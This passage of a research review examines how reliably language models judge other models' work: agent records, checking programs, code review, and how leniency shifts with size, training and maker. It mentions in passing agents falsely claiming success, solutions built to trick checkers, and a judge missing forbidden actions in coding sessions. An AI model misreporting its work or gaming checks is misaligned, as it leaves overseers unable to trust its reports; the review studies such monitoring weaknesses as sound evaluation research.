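| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.8% | 69.7% |
| GPT-4o | 96.8% | 69.0% | 90.7% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 99.8% | 46.3% | 98.8% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 87.2% | 47.7% | 64.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.0% | 92.2% | 30.2% | 77.3% |

The hard set contains 284 of the records, mostly ones the human labellers had disagreed on. Many are failures that read like successes, so low detection rates partly reflect how the researchers chose the records. But the strict judges also rejected many more of the successes. Qwen3-VL-30B approved almost everything and GPT-5.2 rejected most runs, yet both had a balanced accuracy close to the 50% expected from chance.

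In two thirds of all their errors, the judges accepted an unfinished task. Sun and colleagues write that this mistake made up at least 48% of every judge's errors, but that can't be true of GPT-5.2. Its rates on the full set imply that it rejected about 119 finished tasks and accepted only 45 unfinished ones, which would be about 27% of its errors.

The researchers attribute the leniency to the judges' reliance on the agent's own account. When they removed the text of the agent's reasoning and actions, accuracy fell by 7.2 points on average and 22.7% of the verdicts changed. Showing different screenshots changed only 5–7% of the verdicts, no more than running the same judge again with some randomness. Judges were also worse at detecting failures caused by misreading the screen than failures of planning, which are visible in the text.

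These results show that the text matters more than the choice of screenshots. They don't directly show that an agent's claim of success misleads the judge. The text helped judges on balance, since removing it made them less accurate. Removing only the agent's reasoning, while keeping its list of actions, lowered their score by just 1.8 points. A more direct test would change the closing claim from "done" to something neutral and leave the rest of the record unchanged. Judges made the error even though their instructions warned that the agent's history might contain false claims of success.

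### Programs that reject valid work

In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model receives a task and access to the environment in which an agent would carry it out. Without seeing the solutions to be checked, the model writes a program that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 test solutions to 222 tasks. The valid solutions included different ways of reaching the same result. The invalid ones ranged from unfinished work to deliberate attempts to trick the checker.

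All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. They accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of the valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of the invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, accepting 67.4% of the valid solutions and rejecting 94.6% of the invalid ones. Most of the valid solutions that were not accepted were explicitly rejected. In the other cases, the program crashed or gave no usable verdict.

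Most of these rejections came from a minority of the programs. Among the nine models with suitable records, 88–96% of wrongful rejections came from programs that rejected every test solution for their task. In a separate set of 222 programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote at low reasoning effort, 75 rejected everything. The full set accepted 64.0% of valid solutions and detected 95.0% of invalid ones, which implies rates of about 97% and 92% for the other 147 programs. Excluding programs that reject everything is bound to raise the acceptance rate, but most programs in the set either worked well or failed completely, unlike a judge that is slightly too strict with every solution.

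One program checked how an agent handled a credit-card request. Its list of permitted tools left out a harmless lookup, so it treated the lookup as an unauthorised change and rejected all nine valid solutions. Another program had to identify three office items in an order, but its keyword list didn't include headphones, so it found only two and also rejected all nine valid solutions.

The models could test their programs before submitting them. Yin and colleagues examined these tests for 16 flawed programs by GPT-6 Astra. For eight programs, the model had tried only solutions that its mistaken condition happened to allow. For the other eight, no valid solution had passed the model's tests. The researchers chose these programs to explain particular failures, so the even split doesn't indicate how common each weakness is.

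### Why writing a check could reverse the error

A judge will usually approve a solution if it notices nothing wrong, but a checking program approves only solutions that pass every condition. If programs have ten conditions each, and each condition has an independent 5% chance of forbidding something that the task allows, about 40% of the programs (1 − 0.95^10) will reject some valid solutions. A program will reject all the valid solutions if they share the feature it forbids, as the nine credit-card solutions did.

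An unnecessary condition doesn't reduce the detection rate, and it may raise the rate because a faulty solution can fail the condition for a reason unrelated to its fault. Ordinary programming mistakes can also cause rejections. In one task, a program written by GPT-5.6 Sol expected structured data but received a plain user ID, so it rejected every valid solution before examining the customer's order.

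Writing a checking program also requires anticipating every valid solution, while a reader only has to judge one solution and can look up any unexpected tool the agent used. But a program that examines the resulting files or database doesn't rely on the agent's description of what it did, which removes one likely source of leniency. These explanations fit the cases that Yin and colleagues describe, but the researchers didn't have the same models read the same solutions, so their study can't separate the effect of writing a program from the difficulty of the tasks.

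### Leniency across tasks

Four models appear in both *OSReward* and *VerifierBench*, so their rates can be compared. The table lists the acceptance rate on correct work first, then the detection rate.

| Model | Reads agent records | Writes checks for tool calls | Writes checks for results of actions | Writes checks for code changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.1% / 88.9% | 92.1% / 75.9% | 41.2% / 93.3% | 63.4% / 95.6% |
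| GPT-5.5 | 91.8% / 87.8% | 87.4% / 78.2% | 32.3% / 86.7% | 59.1% / 96.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95.7% / 81.8% | 87.9% / 76.7% | 33.6% / 94.0% | 12.8% / 78.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 98.5% / 72.1% | 70.9% / 82.9% | 21.1% / 88.1% | 14.9% / 87.4% |

Some of the programs check tool calls by examining which functions an agent called and with what values. When writing these, the first three models lean towards acceptance, but Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite, a ByteDance model, leans towards rejection. All four lean strongly towards rejection when the program has to judge the results of an agent's actions or a change to existing code. Of all 19 models, eight were more reliable at accepting valid tool calls than at rejecting invalid ones, but none showed this pattern on the other two kinds of task. Writing a program is therefore not enough to make a checker strict. The difference may arise because tool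 calls leave less room for unexpected valid solutions, although Yin and colleagues caution that the groups of tasks also differ in their sources, environments and test solutions.

Models that read the work can also be too strict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a buggy program. The models had to decide, without running the code, whether it met the written requirement. They often rejected correct code, and they made more mistakes when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a fix. In the longest version of the instructions, the yes/no answer comes before the explanation, so the models hadn't yet written anything that could influence their verdict. The request itself may have made them look for faults.

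Some of these rejections are misreadings. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) examined why models had rejected code that passed its tests. In 33% of cases, the model criticised statements that weren't in the code or said that a requirement was missing when the code met it. In another 19%, it misunderstood what a statement did. A few rejections were justified because the tests had missed a fault. Models also accepted faulty code because they didn't know that it needed particular objects from elsewhere in the project, and missing context can cause wrong rejections too.

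A model can be strict when it checks agent records for one thing and lenient when it checks them for another. In *OSReward*, Claude Haiku 4.5 was one of the strict judges of whether an agent had finished its task, but it mostly failed to flag forbidden actions in Apollo Research's coding sessions.

Models are often lenient when they read a finished piece of work and give a single verdict on whether it succeeded, as with the student feedback and the agent records. They are much less consistently lenient when they check code against a requirement or look for faulty steps in mathematics, where Ministral was very strict. For programs that check the results of actions or changes to code, wrongful rejection is the bigger problem. A team that uses Claude Opus 4.8 for several of these jobs would need to measure how often the model wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects work in each job.

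## Are larger models more willing to confirm than smaller ones?

Larger models reject sound work less often than smaller ones, so in one sense they confirm more readily, but they don't reliably catch more of the faulty work. In a broad comparison of sizes, Lu and colleagues found that false acceptance follows no steady trend and often rises with model size. Models that are better at solving problems accept more of their own errors and more of those made by models in the same family, but slightly fewer of those made by unrelated models.

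### Early evidence from critiques

In 2022, it seemed likely that larger models would be better critics. Saunders and colleagues found that larger models wrote more helpful critiques and could use them to improve their own summaries, while small models showed no improvement. Critiques also tended to get better with size on four artificial tasks, including addition, though less consistently.

The models had to criticise every answer, so these results show how well a model finds faults, not how readily it objects. The models had also learned to write critiques from human examples. Lu and colleagues used general-purpose models without such training and let them accept or reject answers.

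### How Lu and colleagues compared sizes

The study covers 37 open models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. The findings about size come from the 21 post-trained models, which belong to the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families.

The models solved problems from nine benchmarks and then checked one another's solutions. Six benchmarks use existing questions on grade-school and competition mathematics, common sense, graduate-level science, and exam subjects in the sciences and social sciences. The researchers generated the other three, which consist of Sudoku grids with 12 empty cells, multiplications of two 4×4 matrices, and short logical formulas that the model had to make true by setting each variable to true or false.

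The verifier was told that it was a teacher evaluating a student's answer. It had to consider whether the answer was accurate and fully addressed the question, and whether the reasoning was sound, then explain its analysis and give a verdict. Every solution was presented as a student's, with no label identifying the model that wrote it. If a verifier treated its own work differently, it must have been responding to the solution itself.

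Lu and colleagues averaged each verifier's error rates separately for self-verification, same-family verification and cross-family verification. The same-family average excludes the verifier's own solutions.

### Fewer false alarms, but irregular detection

Larger models gave more accurate verdicts and had consistently lower false-alarm rates. False-acceptance rates changed much less regularly with size and often rose, for example when DeepSeek models checked other DeepSeek models.

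A verifier can become more lenient in this way without accepting any more faulty work. Suppose a hypothetical small verifier rejects 30% of correct solutions and accepts 30% of faulty ones, which gives d′ = 1.05 and c = 0. A larger verifier rejects only 10% of correct solutions but still accepts 30% of faulty ones, which gives d′ = 1.81 and c = 0.38. The larger verifier is better at telling correct solutions from faulty ones, but it is also biased towards acceptance, because it improved only by rejecting fewer correct solutions. If half of all solutions are correct, the share of accepted solutions that are correct rises only from 70% to 75%. A larger verifier that is more accurate therefore doesn't necessarily let through fewer errors.

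Lu and colleagues also compared each verifier's error rates with its accuracy at solving problems. Better solvers had higher false-acceptance rates on their own solutions and on those of other models in the same family, but slightly lower rates on solutions from unrelated models. This result fits neither of the two guesses about size, because both imply that the false-acceptance rate should move in the same direction whichever model wrote the solution.

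The cross-family results are the fairest test of size because every model in a family checks the same set of unrelated generators. In self-verification, a larger verifier checks a larger generator, whose remaining errors may be harder to notice. In same-family verification, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model checks only smaller siblings and the 0.5-billion-parameter model checks only larger ones, so larger verifiers have the easier task if weaker models make more obvious errors. Subtler errors are therefore an unlikely explanation when false acceptance still rises with size within a family, as it did for DeepSeek. They could explain more of the trend between false acceptance and solving accuracy, which combines all four families, because strong models in that comparison often have strong siblings to check.

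### Who benefits from a larger verifier

Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, and in that case it didn't increase with the model's solving accuracy. It increased slightly with solving accuracy when models checked others from the same family, and it was largest when they checked models from a different family.

Part of this difference arises because an accurate generator leaves less room for gain. A verifier that accepts 95% of correct solutions and 40% of faulty ones gains 5.5 points with a generator that is right 90% of the time, and 20.4 points with one that is right half the time. A strong model checking itself is in the first situation, and one checking weaker, unrelated models is closer to the second. The strong model would show a much larger cross-family gain even if it judged all solutions the same way. The false-acceptance rates are therefore better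 evidence that models are lenient towards their own work.

To test verifier gain against actual resampling, Lu and colleagues took the three smallest post-trained models from each family and tried all 144 combinations of generator and verifier. The generator had up to ten attempts at each problem, and if the verifier rejected them all, the researchers used the last one. Verifier gain correlated considerably more strongly with the actual improvement with ten attempts than with three. This makes sense because verifier gain describes what happens with unlimited attempts, and a strict verifier may reject all of the first three. No model in the test had more than 14 billion parameters.

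A strong correlation means that verifier gain is useful for ranking combinations, but accuracy may rise by less than the gain suggests. For example, a generator might always solve half of the problems and never solve the other half. A verifier that accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 30% of its faulty ones has a gain of 25 points, because 75% of the accepted solutions are correct. But repeated attempts wouldn't improve accuracy, because the generator would never solve the hard problems, and more attempts would only make the verifier more likely to accept a wrong solution.

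The gains also varied with the type of problem and were largest for mathematics, Sudoku and the logical formulas. Filling in a Sudoku can take a long search, but checking a completed grid only requires looking for repeated digits. Gains were smaller for factual questions, because checking a fact usually requires knowing it, and a verifier that couldn't have answered the question has little basis for judging the answer. They were also smaller for matrix multiplication, because there is no comparable shortcut for checking the product. Lu and colleagues averaged their size trends over all nine benchmarks, so a trend may be stronger for some types of problem than for others.

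### Why models approve work that resembles their own

Lu and colleagues tested whether the similarity between two models' solutions could explain verifiers' leniency towards models from their own family. They converted each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that similar texts get similar lists. For each pair of models, they measured how similar the embeddings of their solutions were and averaged this over all problems. They used the same 12 models as in the resampling test, which gave 24 same-family and 108 cross-family generator-verifier pairs.

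The verifier accepted faulty solutions more often when its own solutions were more similar to the generator's, both within model families and between them. In cross-family verification, greater similarity also went with a lower verifier gain. False acceptance still rose with similarity when the researchers measured similarity by the probability that the verifier assigned to the generator's text.

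The correlation has at least two possible explanations. The verifier may favor solutions written in a familiar style, or it may make the same mistake as the generator. If a verifier works out the problem itself and gets the same wrong answer, the generator's solution will look correct however it is written.

An experiment by Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, helps to separate the two. Five open models answered questions about long texts and then chose between their own answer and another model's, in cases where only one was right. Larger models were more accurate judges overall, but their accuracy dropped more when their own answer was the wrong one. DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answer to be better in 73% of comparisons, although it was better in only 66%. The weaker models underrated their own answers. (Some of the drop is to be expected, since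 the questions that a strong model answers wrongly are probably hard ones.)

Mahbub and Feng then replaced two words in each judge's own answer with synonyms. The judges became less likely to prefer their own wrong answers, so style must have some effect. They then had each judge rewrite the other model's answer in its own words, so that both had the same style. This made the judges more likely to prefer their own wrong answers. Mahbub and Feng conclude that once style no longer distinguished the answers, the judge chose the one it agreed with. If the same is true of the verifiers in Lu and colleagues' study, rewording a solution would help only to a limited extent, and a verifier would have to make different mistakes from the generator.

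Lu and colleagues offer another reason why strong models gain little from checking their own solutions. The models may already have checked them while solving the problem. The researchers searched for phrases such as "wait", "let me check" and "that's wrong", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those by Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. If a model has already corrected the errors it can recognise, it will find few more in a second check.

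This could also explain a disagreement with earlier work. According to Lu and colleagues, Song and colleagues (2025) found that the benefit of self-verification grows with pre-training compute. But Song and colleagues studied older model families, and the older families in the newer study, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, also benefited more from checking themselves than Qwen3 and DeepSeek did. The evidence for this explanation is still only a correlation across four families. Writing "wait" doesn't prove that a model rechecked anything, and the families that write it most are also strong solvers, which leaves them less room to improve.

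### The effect of reasoning training

Training can change how willing a verifier is to confirm, even when its size stays the same. Lu and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models before and after post-training, which included reinforcement learning for reasoning. Post-training improved average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3.

After post-training, models in both families rejected fewer of their own correct solutions but accepted more of their own faulty ones, and they gained less from self-verification. Qwen3 models also accepted more faulty solutions from other models in their family. But verification of solutions from unrelated models improved substantially, especially for Qwen3. Post-training therefore had much the same effect as greater solving ability in the comparison across models.

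Each model has the same number of parameters before and after post-training, so size can't explain these changes. It's less clear which part of the training was responsible. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, and a model that has only been pre-trained may give poor verdicts because it doesn't do what it is asked. In self-verification, post-training also changes the solutions being checked. The generator no longer makes some of its old errors, and those that remain may be harder to detect.

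### Small judges lean both ways

If leniency came with size, small models should be consistently strict. Two studies that include many small judges found otherwise.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on 64,824 solutions to problems in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The judges saw a reference answer, so they mainly had to decide whether the solution agreed with it. They gave either a verdict of at most 10 tokens or a longer answer with their reasoning. The table lists accuracy for the judges from three families.

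| Judge | Short verdict | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 43.2% | 65.5% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 86.8% | 83.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 73.9% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 77.7% | 76.9% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 77.5% | 86.6% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 67.9% | 76.4% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 84.1% | 86.0% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 87.6% | 87.8% |
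| Qwen3, 8 billion | 89.0% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 89.5% | 87.9% |

The smallest judges improved a great deal with size, but Qwen3 judges improved little above 4 billion parameters. Model family also mattered. Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, reached 88.2% with short verdicts, nearly 11 points more than the Qwen2.5 judge with 7 billion.

For the three best judges, Phi-4 and the two largest Qwen3 models, about 60–65% of the errors in short verdicts were false acceptances. When most solutions are correct, this share understates how lenient a judge is. Suppose four in five solutions are correct and a judge is 89.5% accurate, with false acceptances making up 62.5% of its errors. It would accept about 33% of the faulty solutions and reject only about 5% of the correct ones. Laddha and colleagues don't report how the balance of errors changes with size, so their result shows that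 good small judges can be lenient but not whether larger ones are more lenient.

The labels may also exaggerate the leniency. A program compared each solution's final answer with the reference, and it labelled a solution incorrect if it couldn't find an answer. If such a solution did contain the correct answer, a judge that accepted it would appear to have accepted a faulty one. This might help explain a strange result on HellaSwag, a test in which the solver picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. With reasoning, all six Phi-4 and Qwen3 judges with 4 billion to 14 billion parameters scored between 79.2% and 79.7%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low scores to the common sense that the questions require. But the judges had the reference answers, and such similar scores suggest that errors in the labels may have limited the scores. If so, these errors would also hide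 some of the benefit of size.

Small models can be either too strict or too lenient when they grade images. In *SketchJudge*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models to grade 1,015 hand-drawn diagrams, of which 470 were correct. The drawings answered geometry and physics questions or showed charts and flowcharts, and the models could compare each one with a clean reference diagram. Qwen2.5-VL-3B was very strict and rejected many correct drawings, while Gemma-3-4B was very lenient and accepted many faulty ones. Their accuracy was about 54% and 53% respectively, little better than guessing.

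GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were more balanced, but a much larger member of the strict Qwen family was still strict. Qwen2.5-VL-72B rejected 51.1% of correct drawings and accepted 18.5% of faulty ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted about the same share of faulty drawings, 18.8%, but rejected only 26.3% of correct ones.

Some of the strictness may come from poor vision. A judge that misreads a shaky line as a missing connection will reject a correct drawing even if it is willing to accept sound work. Results on drawings therefore don't transfer directly to written reasoning, where the verifier can read every word.

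### Bias in stronger judges

Other biases do weaken as judges become more capable. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) tested for bias by having judges pick the better of two responses. The judges were four Qwen3 models with 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and four successive releases of MiniMax M2. Qwen3-1.7B changed its choice in 32.0% of cases when the order of the responses was reversed, compared with 11.7–14.7% for the MiniMax models. A measure of how strongly harmless extra text affected the verdict fell from 54.7% for the smallest Qwen3 judge to about 13% for MiniMax. Across the eight judges, the more accurate ones changed their choices less often when the order was reversed (correlation −0.96).

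These biases are different from leniency. A judge that has to choose between two responses can't accept or reject both, so we can't tell from its choices how much evidence of a fault it needs before it rejects a response. The study does show that one kind of unreliability can decrease as models become more capable while another, such as false acceptance, doesn't.

Accuracy didn't improve steadily. Yang and colleagues made 18 comparisons between neighbouring models, and only two differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, both of them improvements from Qwen3-1.7B to Qwen3-4B. On LLMBar, a test designed to mislead judges, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% between these two sizes, and the 32-billion-parameter model reached 67.8%. On PandaLM, a separate test set, the smallest Qwen3 judge scored 77.9% and the largest 76.9%. None of the differences between neighbouring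 MiniMax releases was significant.

### Differences between makers

Models from different companies can grade the same material with very different severity. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 3,000 chatbot messages from conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. All three used the same instructions and a scale from 0 to 5. The average overall score was 4.56 from Gemini, 4.05 from GPT and 3.67 from Claude.

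The models differed most where leniency could do the most harm. Claude marked 30.8% of the relevant messages as failures in crisis handling, compared with 9.7% for Gemini. GPT marked 28.6% of messages as failures to keep appropriate boundaries with the user, compared with 5.4% for Gemini. A psychologist also graded 173 of the messages, and Gemini's scores for crisis handling were on average 1.89 points higher than the psychologist's.

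Gemini gave especially high scores to messages that a Gemini model had written, averaging 4.14 compared with 3.16 from the other two judges. GPT and Claude each graded messages from their own makers' models about 0.12 points more harshly. So the leniency towards a model's own family that Lu and colleagues found in strong solvers is not universal, at least when grading the tone and safety of a conversation.

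These results don't establish which maker's models are the most lenient verifiers of reasoning. The comparison relies on one psychologist, who helped design the grading scale, and Keeman and Keeman belong to a company that has developed its own judge. The three models also hold different places in their makers' product ranges. Gemini 2.5 Flash was clearly the most lenient here, but its leniency depends on what it has to judge. With the hand-drawn diagrams, the share of correct work it rejected was larger than the share of faulty work it accepted.

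### What else changes with size

Comparisons between model sizes, like those between price tiers, also reflect differences in data and training, and Lu and colleagues' results on Qwen show how much post-training alone can matter. Comparisons across families add differences in age and design. Yang and colleagues point out that even comparing successive MiniMax releases can't isolate the effect of one kind of training, because the developer may have changed several things at once.

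Model families with different names can also be related. The DeepSeek models in Lu and colleagues' study are smaller Qwen models further trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. When one of them checked a Qwen2.5 solution, Lu and colleagues counted this as cross-family verification, although the two models may have shared much of their early training. If models are more lenient towards related models, including such cases would make cross-family verification look slightly worse than it is between unrelated models.

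A model's size can mean its total number of parameters or the number it uses for each token, which in some models is only a fraction of the total. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, one of the verifiers in Mazaheri and Mazaheri's study of earlier repairs, has about 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. It could count as large or small, depending on which number matters for checking.

Missing verdicts can also distort comparisons. Lu and colleagues discarded answers that didn't give a final result in the required format. If small verifiers more often fail to give a verdict on confusing solutions, their error rates will be measured on a somewhat easier set. This could make them look more or less lenient than they are, since the missing verdicts could have been either acceptances or rejections.

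Comparing models of different sizes from a single company's release would reduce some of these problems. None of these studies compares Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, or the nano, mini and full versions of a GPT model, on the same solutions. *OSReward* found that Claude Haiku 4.5 was stricter than Claude Opus 4.8 towards successful agents, but the two models come from different generations, so the difference can't be attributed to size.

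## When is a small checker as good as a large one?

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a verifier with 7 billion parameters did about as well as GPT-4o mainly where neither helped much. A weak model may be more useful if it suggests revisions, judges a debate or decides only the cases where its confidence is high. But in the studies of these roles, the results depended heavily on a stronger model or an answer key.

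### How the study separated difficulty from ability

Zhou and colleagues used the same 15 models as generators and verifiers, so every model checked solutions by all 15, including its own. Twelve benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 exam questions from 14 academic subjects, and 901 questions that required reasoning about short texts or graduate-level science.

Each of the 15 models attempted every problem 64 times. The researchers defined a model's solving ability as the share of its attempts that were right, and a problem's difficulty as the share of all attempts at it that were right. A problem that scores 0.2 is hard, because only a fifth of the attempts at it succeeded.

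The verifiers checked eight of the 64 solutions, four correct and four faulty when a generator had produced enough of each. If a verifier ran out of space before reaching a verdict, the researchers counted this as half an acceptance and half a rejection, whereas Lu and colleagues had discarded such cases.

### Hard problems cause false alarms

In all three subject areas and every model family, verifiers accepted a larger share of the correct solutions when the problems were easier. The detection rate had no clear relationship with difficulty.

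A likely reason is that verifiers often compare a solution with their own answer, as GPT-4o did in the problem with the coloured balls, and their answers are more often wrong on hard problems. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini search GPT-4o's reviews for such mistakes, and it found them in 39.1% of the false alarms on hard problems. Most of these false alarms must have had another cause, unless GPT-4.1-mini overlooked many of the mistakes.

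Some false alarms occur because the checker reads a question differently from the people who wrote the answer key. In one problem, the premises state that platypuses are mammals without teeth, and the model has to decide whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because no premise rules out an animal being both a mammal and a reptile. Qwen2.5-72B rejected a solution with this answer on the grounds that platypuses are clearly not reptiles. That is an error in formal logic, but many human readers would make it too.

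On the hardest questions about short texts, the verifiers' balanced accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing. This can happen when a verifier judges a solution by comparing its answer with the verifier's own. Suppose a verifier always answers a three-option question incorrectly. It then rejects every correct solution. If the verifier and the model that wrote the faulty solutions both choose at random between the two wrong answers, the verifier detects half of those solutions, so its balanced accuracy is 25%. The exam questions have ten options, so a verifier that was always wrong would detect eight-ninths of the faulty solutions, and its balanced accuracy would be about 44%.

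### Strong generators make errors that are harder to detect

The detection rate depended much more on which model had written the solution. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the faulty solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B, a much better solver. The researchers compared generators only on problems for which all 15 had produced at least one faulty solution, so the difference isn't due to strong generators failing only on harder problems. Checkers accepted correct solutions at a high rate in nearly all pairings of checker and generator, and the rate rose slightly with the generator's ability.

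Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of the correct solutions from both generators. Then discrimination (d′) falls from 2.1 with the weak generator to 0.7 with the strong one, and the criterion (c) rises from 0.6 to 1.3. The higher c makes the verifier look much more lenient with the strong generator, although it rejects correct solutions equally often in both cases. The strong generator's faulty solutions are harder to tell from correct ones, which lowers the detection rate even if the verifier's threshold stays the same.

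To find out why weak generators' errors are easier to detect, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 faulty solutions for contradictions, basic mathematical mistakes and missing final answers. These flaws were less common in solutions from stronger generators. The two faulty solutions to the problem about primes fit this pattern.

Mistakes in the answer keys could also contribute. When a key is wrong, a strong generator will often still give the correct answer, which the study will then count as faulty. The researchers compared answers in several ways to avoid marking equivalent ones as wrong, but this wouldn't reveal a mistake in the key.

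A good verifier helps a weaker generator more than a stronger one, because the weaker generator's errors are easier to catch. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the smaller Gemma2-9B. After GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions, the gap shrank to 2.5 points. For most other pairs of generators, filtering closed less of the gap, typically 30–50% over a whole subject area.

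A team with one large model and one small one might therefore use the large one as the checker. On the same 181 problems, Qwen3-4B alone was right 93.8% of the time and GPT-4o alone 95.2%. When GPT-4o checked Qwen3-4B's solutions, 95.4% of those it accepted were right. GPT-4o used 193 tokens per check and 482 per solution when it solved the problems itself.

The 193 tokens can't include what GPT-4o had to read, because Qwen3-4B's solutions averaged 551 tokens. On the price lists for Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one. At that ratio, reading the solution would cost as much as writing another 110 tokens. Using GPT-4o to solve a problem would then cost about 1.6 times as much as using it to check a solution, instead of 2.5 times, not counting the cost of running Qwen3-4B.

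### What a more able verifier adds

On average across all problems, better solvers were better verifiers, and the relationship was nearly linear. The relationship was different when Zhou and colleagues separated the problems by difficulty.

On medium problems, which models solved in 40–50% of attempts, verifiers' balanced accuracy rose steadily but only modestly with their solving ability. In mathematics, Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of these problems and had a balanced accuracy of about 75%, compared with about 70% for a model that solved about half of them.

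Being better at solving hard problems made little difference to how well a model checked solutions to them. On mathematics problems that models solved in 20–30% of attempts, Qwen3-32B answered correctly about 60% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, but both had a balanced accuracy of about 70% as checkers. The researchers suggest that verifiers need to be much better at solving such problems before their checking improves, and that none of the models tested was good enough.

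On very easy problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of them, yet their balanced accuracies as verifiers differed by about 10 points. A model that can solve a problem can therefore still miss what is wrong with another model's solution. These averages also include each verifier's own solutions and those of related models. Strong solvers tend to judge such solutions more leniently, which could hide some of the benefit of solving ability.

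### GPT-4o and a 7-billion-parameter verifier

For a direct test of whether a cheap verifier could replace an expensive one, the researchers compared the verifier gains of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B.

GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B produced similar gains as verifiers on very easy problems, on very hard ones, and on the solutions of strong generators. On very easy problems, both accepted nearly all the correct work, and there were few errors to remove. On very hard ones, GPT-4o's greater ability hardly helped. With strong generators, both missed many errors. On questions about short texts, Qwen2.5-7B detected more of the strongest generator's errors than GPT-4o, although both detected fewer than half. GPT-4o was still slightly better overall because it rejected less correct work.

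These results are not a good reason to choose the small verifier, because neither verifier improved accuracy by more than about 10 points in these cases, and often by less. When both checkers add almost nothing, it makes more sense to use neither. The small verifier would be worth choosing if it matched the large one where checking helps a lot, but GPT-4o was clearly better on problems of intermediate difficulty, where checking helped most.

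Verifiers with similar gains can also differ substantially in how many faulty solutions they accept. Suppose a generator writes 10,000 solutions to easy problems and 300 are faulty. A small verifier and a large one both accept 98% of the correct solutions, but the small one detects 50% of the faulty ones and the large one 70%. Their gains are close, at 1.4 and 2.1 percentage points, but the small verifier accepts 150 faulty solutions and the large one 90. Someone who only wants a higher average score could ignore that difference, but a hospital or a bank probably couldn't.

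The researchers also measured both verifiers' balanced accuracy on half of the problems and used the result to choose one for the other half. On the hardest problems, the difference in balanced accuracy was small, and so was the benefit of using GPT-4o. On somewhat easier problems, the difference was large and GPT-4o improved the results substantially. This method is practical if a set of labelled solutions is available, and it is a better guide than model size.

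The models in this comparison (GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) came out in 2024, and much better solvers now exist at every price. The researchers tested whether some of their findings held for newer or larger verifiers. Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which reason at length before answering, showed the two main trends: they accepted more correct work on easier problems and detected fewer of the errors made by strong generators. Unlike the other models, they also detected more errors when problems were easier. Qwen3-235B showed both main trends in mathematics, as did Qwen2.5-72B with two other wordings of the instructions.

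None of these extra tests compared a small verifier with a large one the way the researchers compared Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o. Strong generators probably still make errors that are hard to detect. We don't know whether a current small model and a current large one would perform about equally well in the same cases, and problems that were very hard for 2024 models may now be of medium difficulty.

### A weak model as a critic

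Jin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, gave the weak model an easier job than reaching a verdict. A strong model answers a question, a weak model comments on the answer, and the strong model revises it. The comment may only need to suggest that a condition is missing or that a special case needs attention. It doesn't have to identify the error or supply the right answer, because the strong model can work out the rest.

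The researchers tested two pairs. Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, received comments from Phi-4-mini, with 3.8 billion. Qwen3-8B received comments from Qwen3-1.7B.

| Test | Strong model alone, one attempt | With weak critic, one attempt | Strong model alone, any of 16 right | With weak critic, any of 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (Phi-4) | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
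| Following precise instructions (Phi-4) | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Competition mathematics (Qwen3) | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

With one attempt, the improvement was large only for following instructions. In mathematics it was two more problems out of 60. In the last two columns, a question counts as answered if any of 16 attempts was right, so these scores show what the model could achieve if someone reliably picked out the right attempt. The science questions have four options, and 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time, so comments that only made the answers more varied could have raised the science score.

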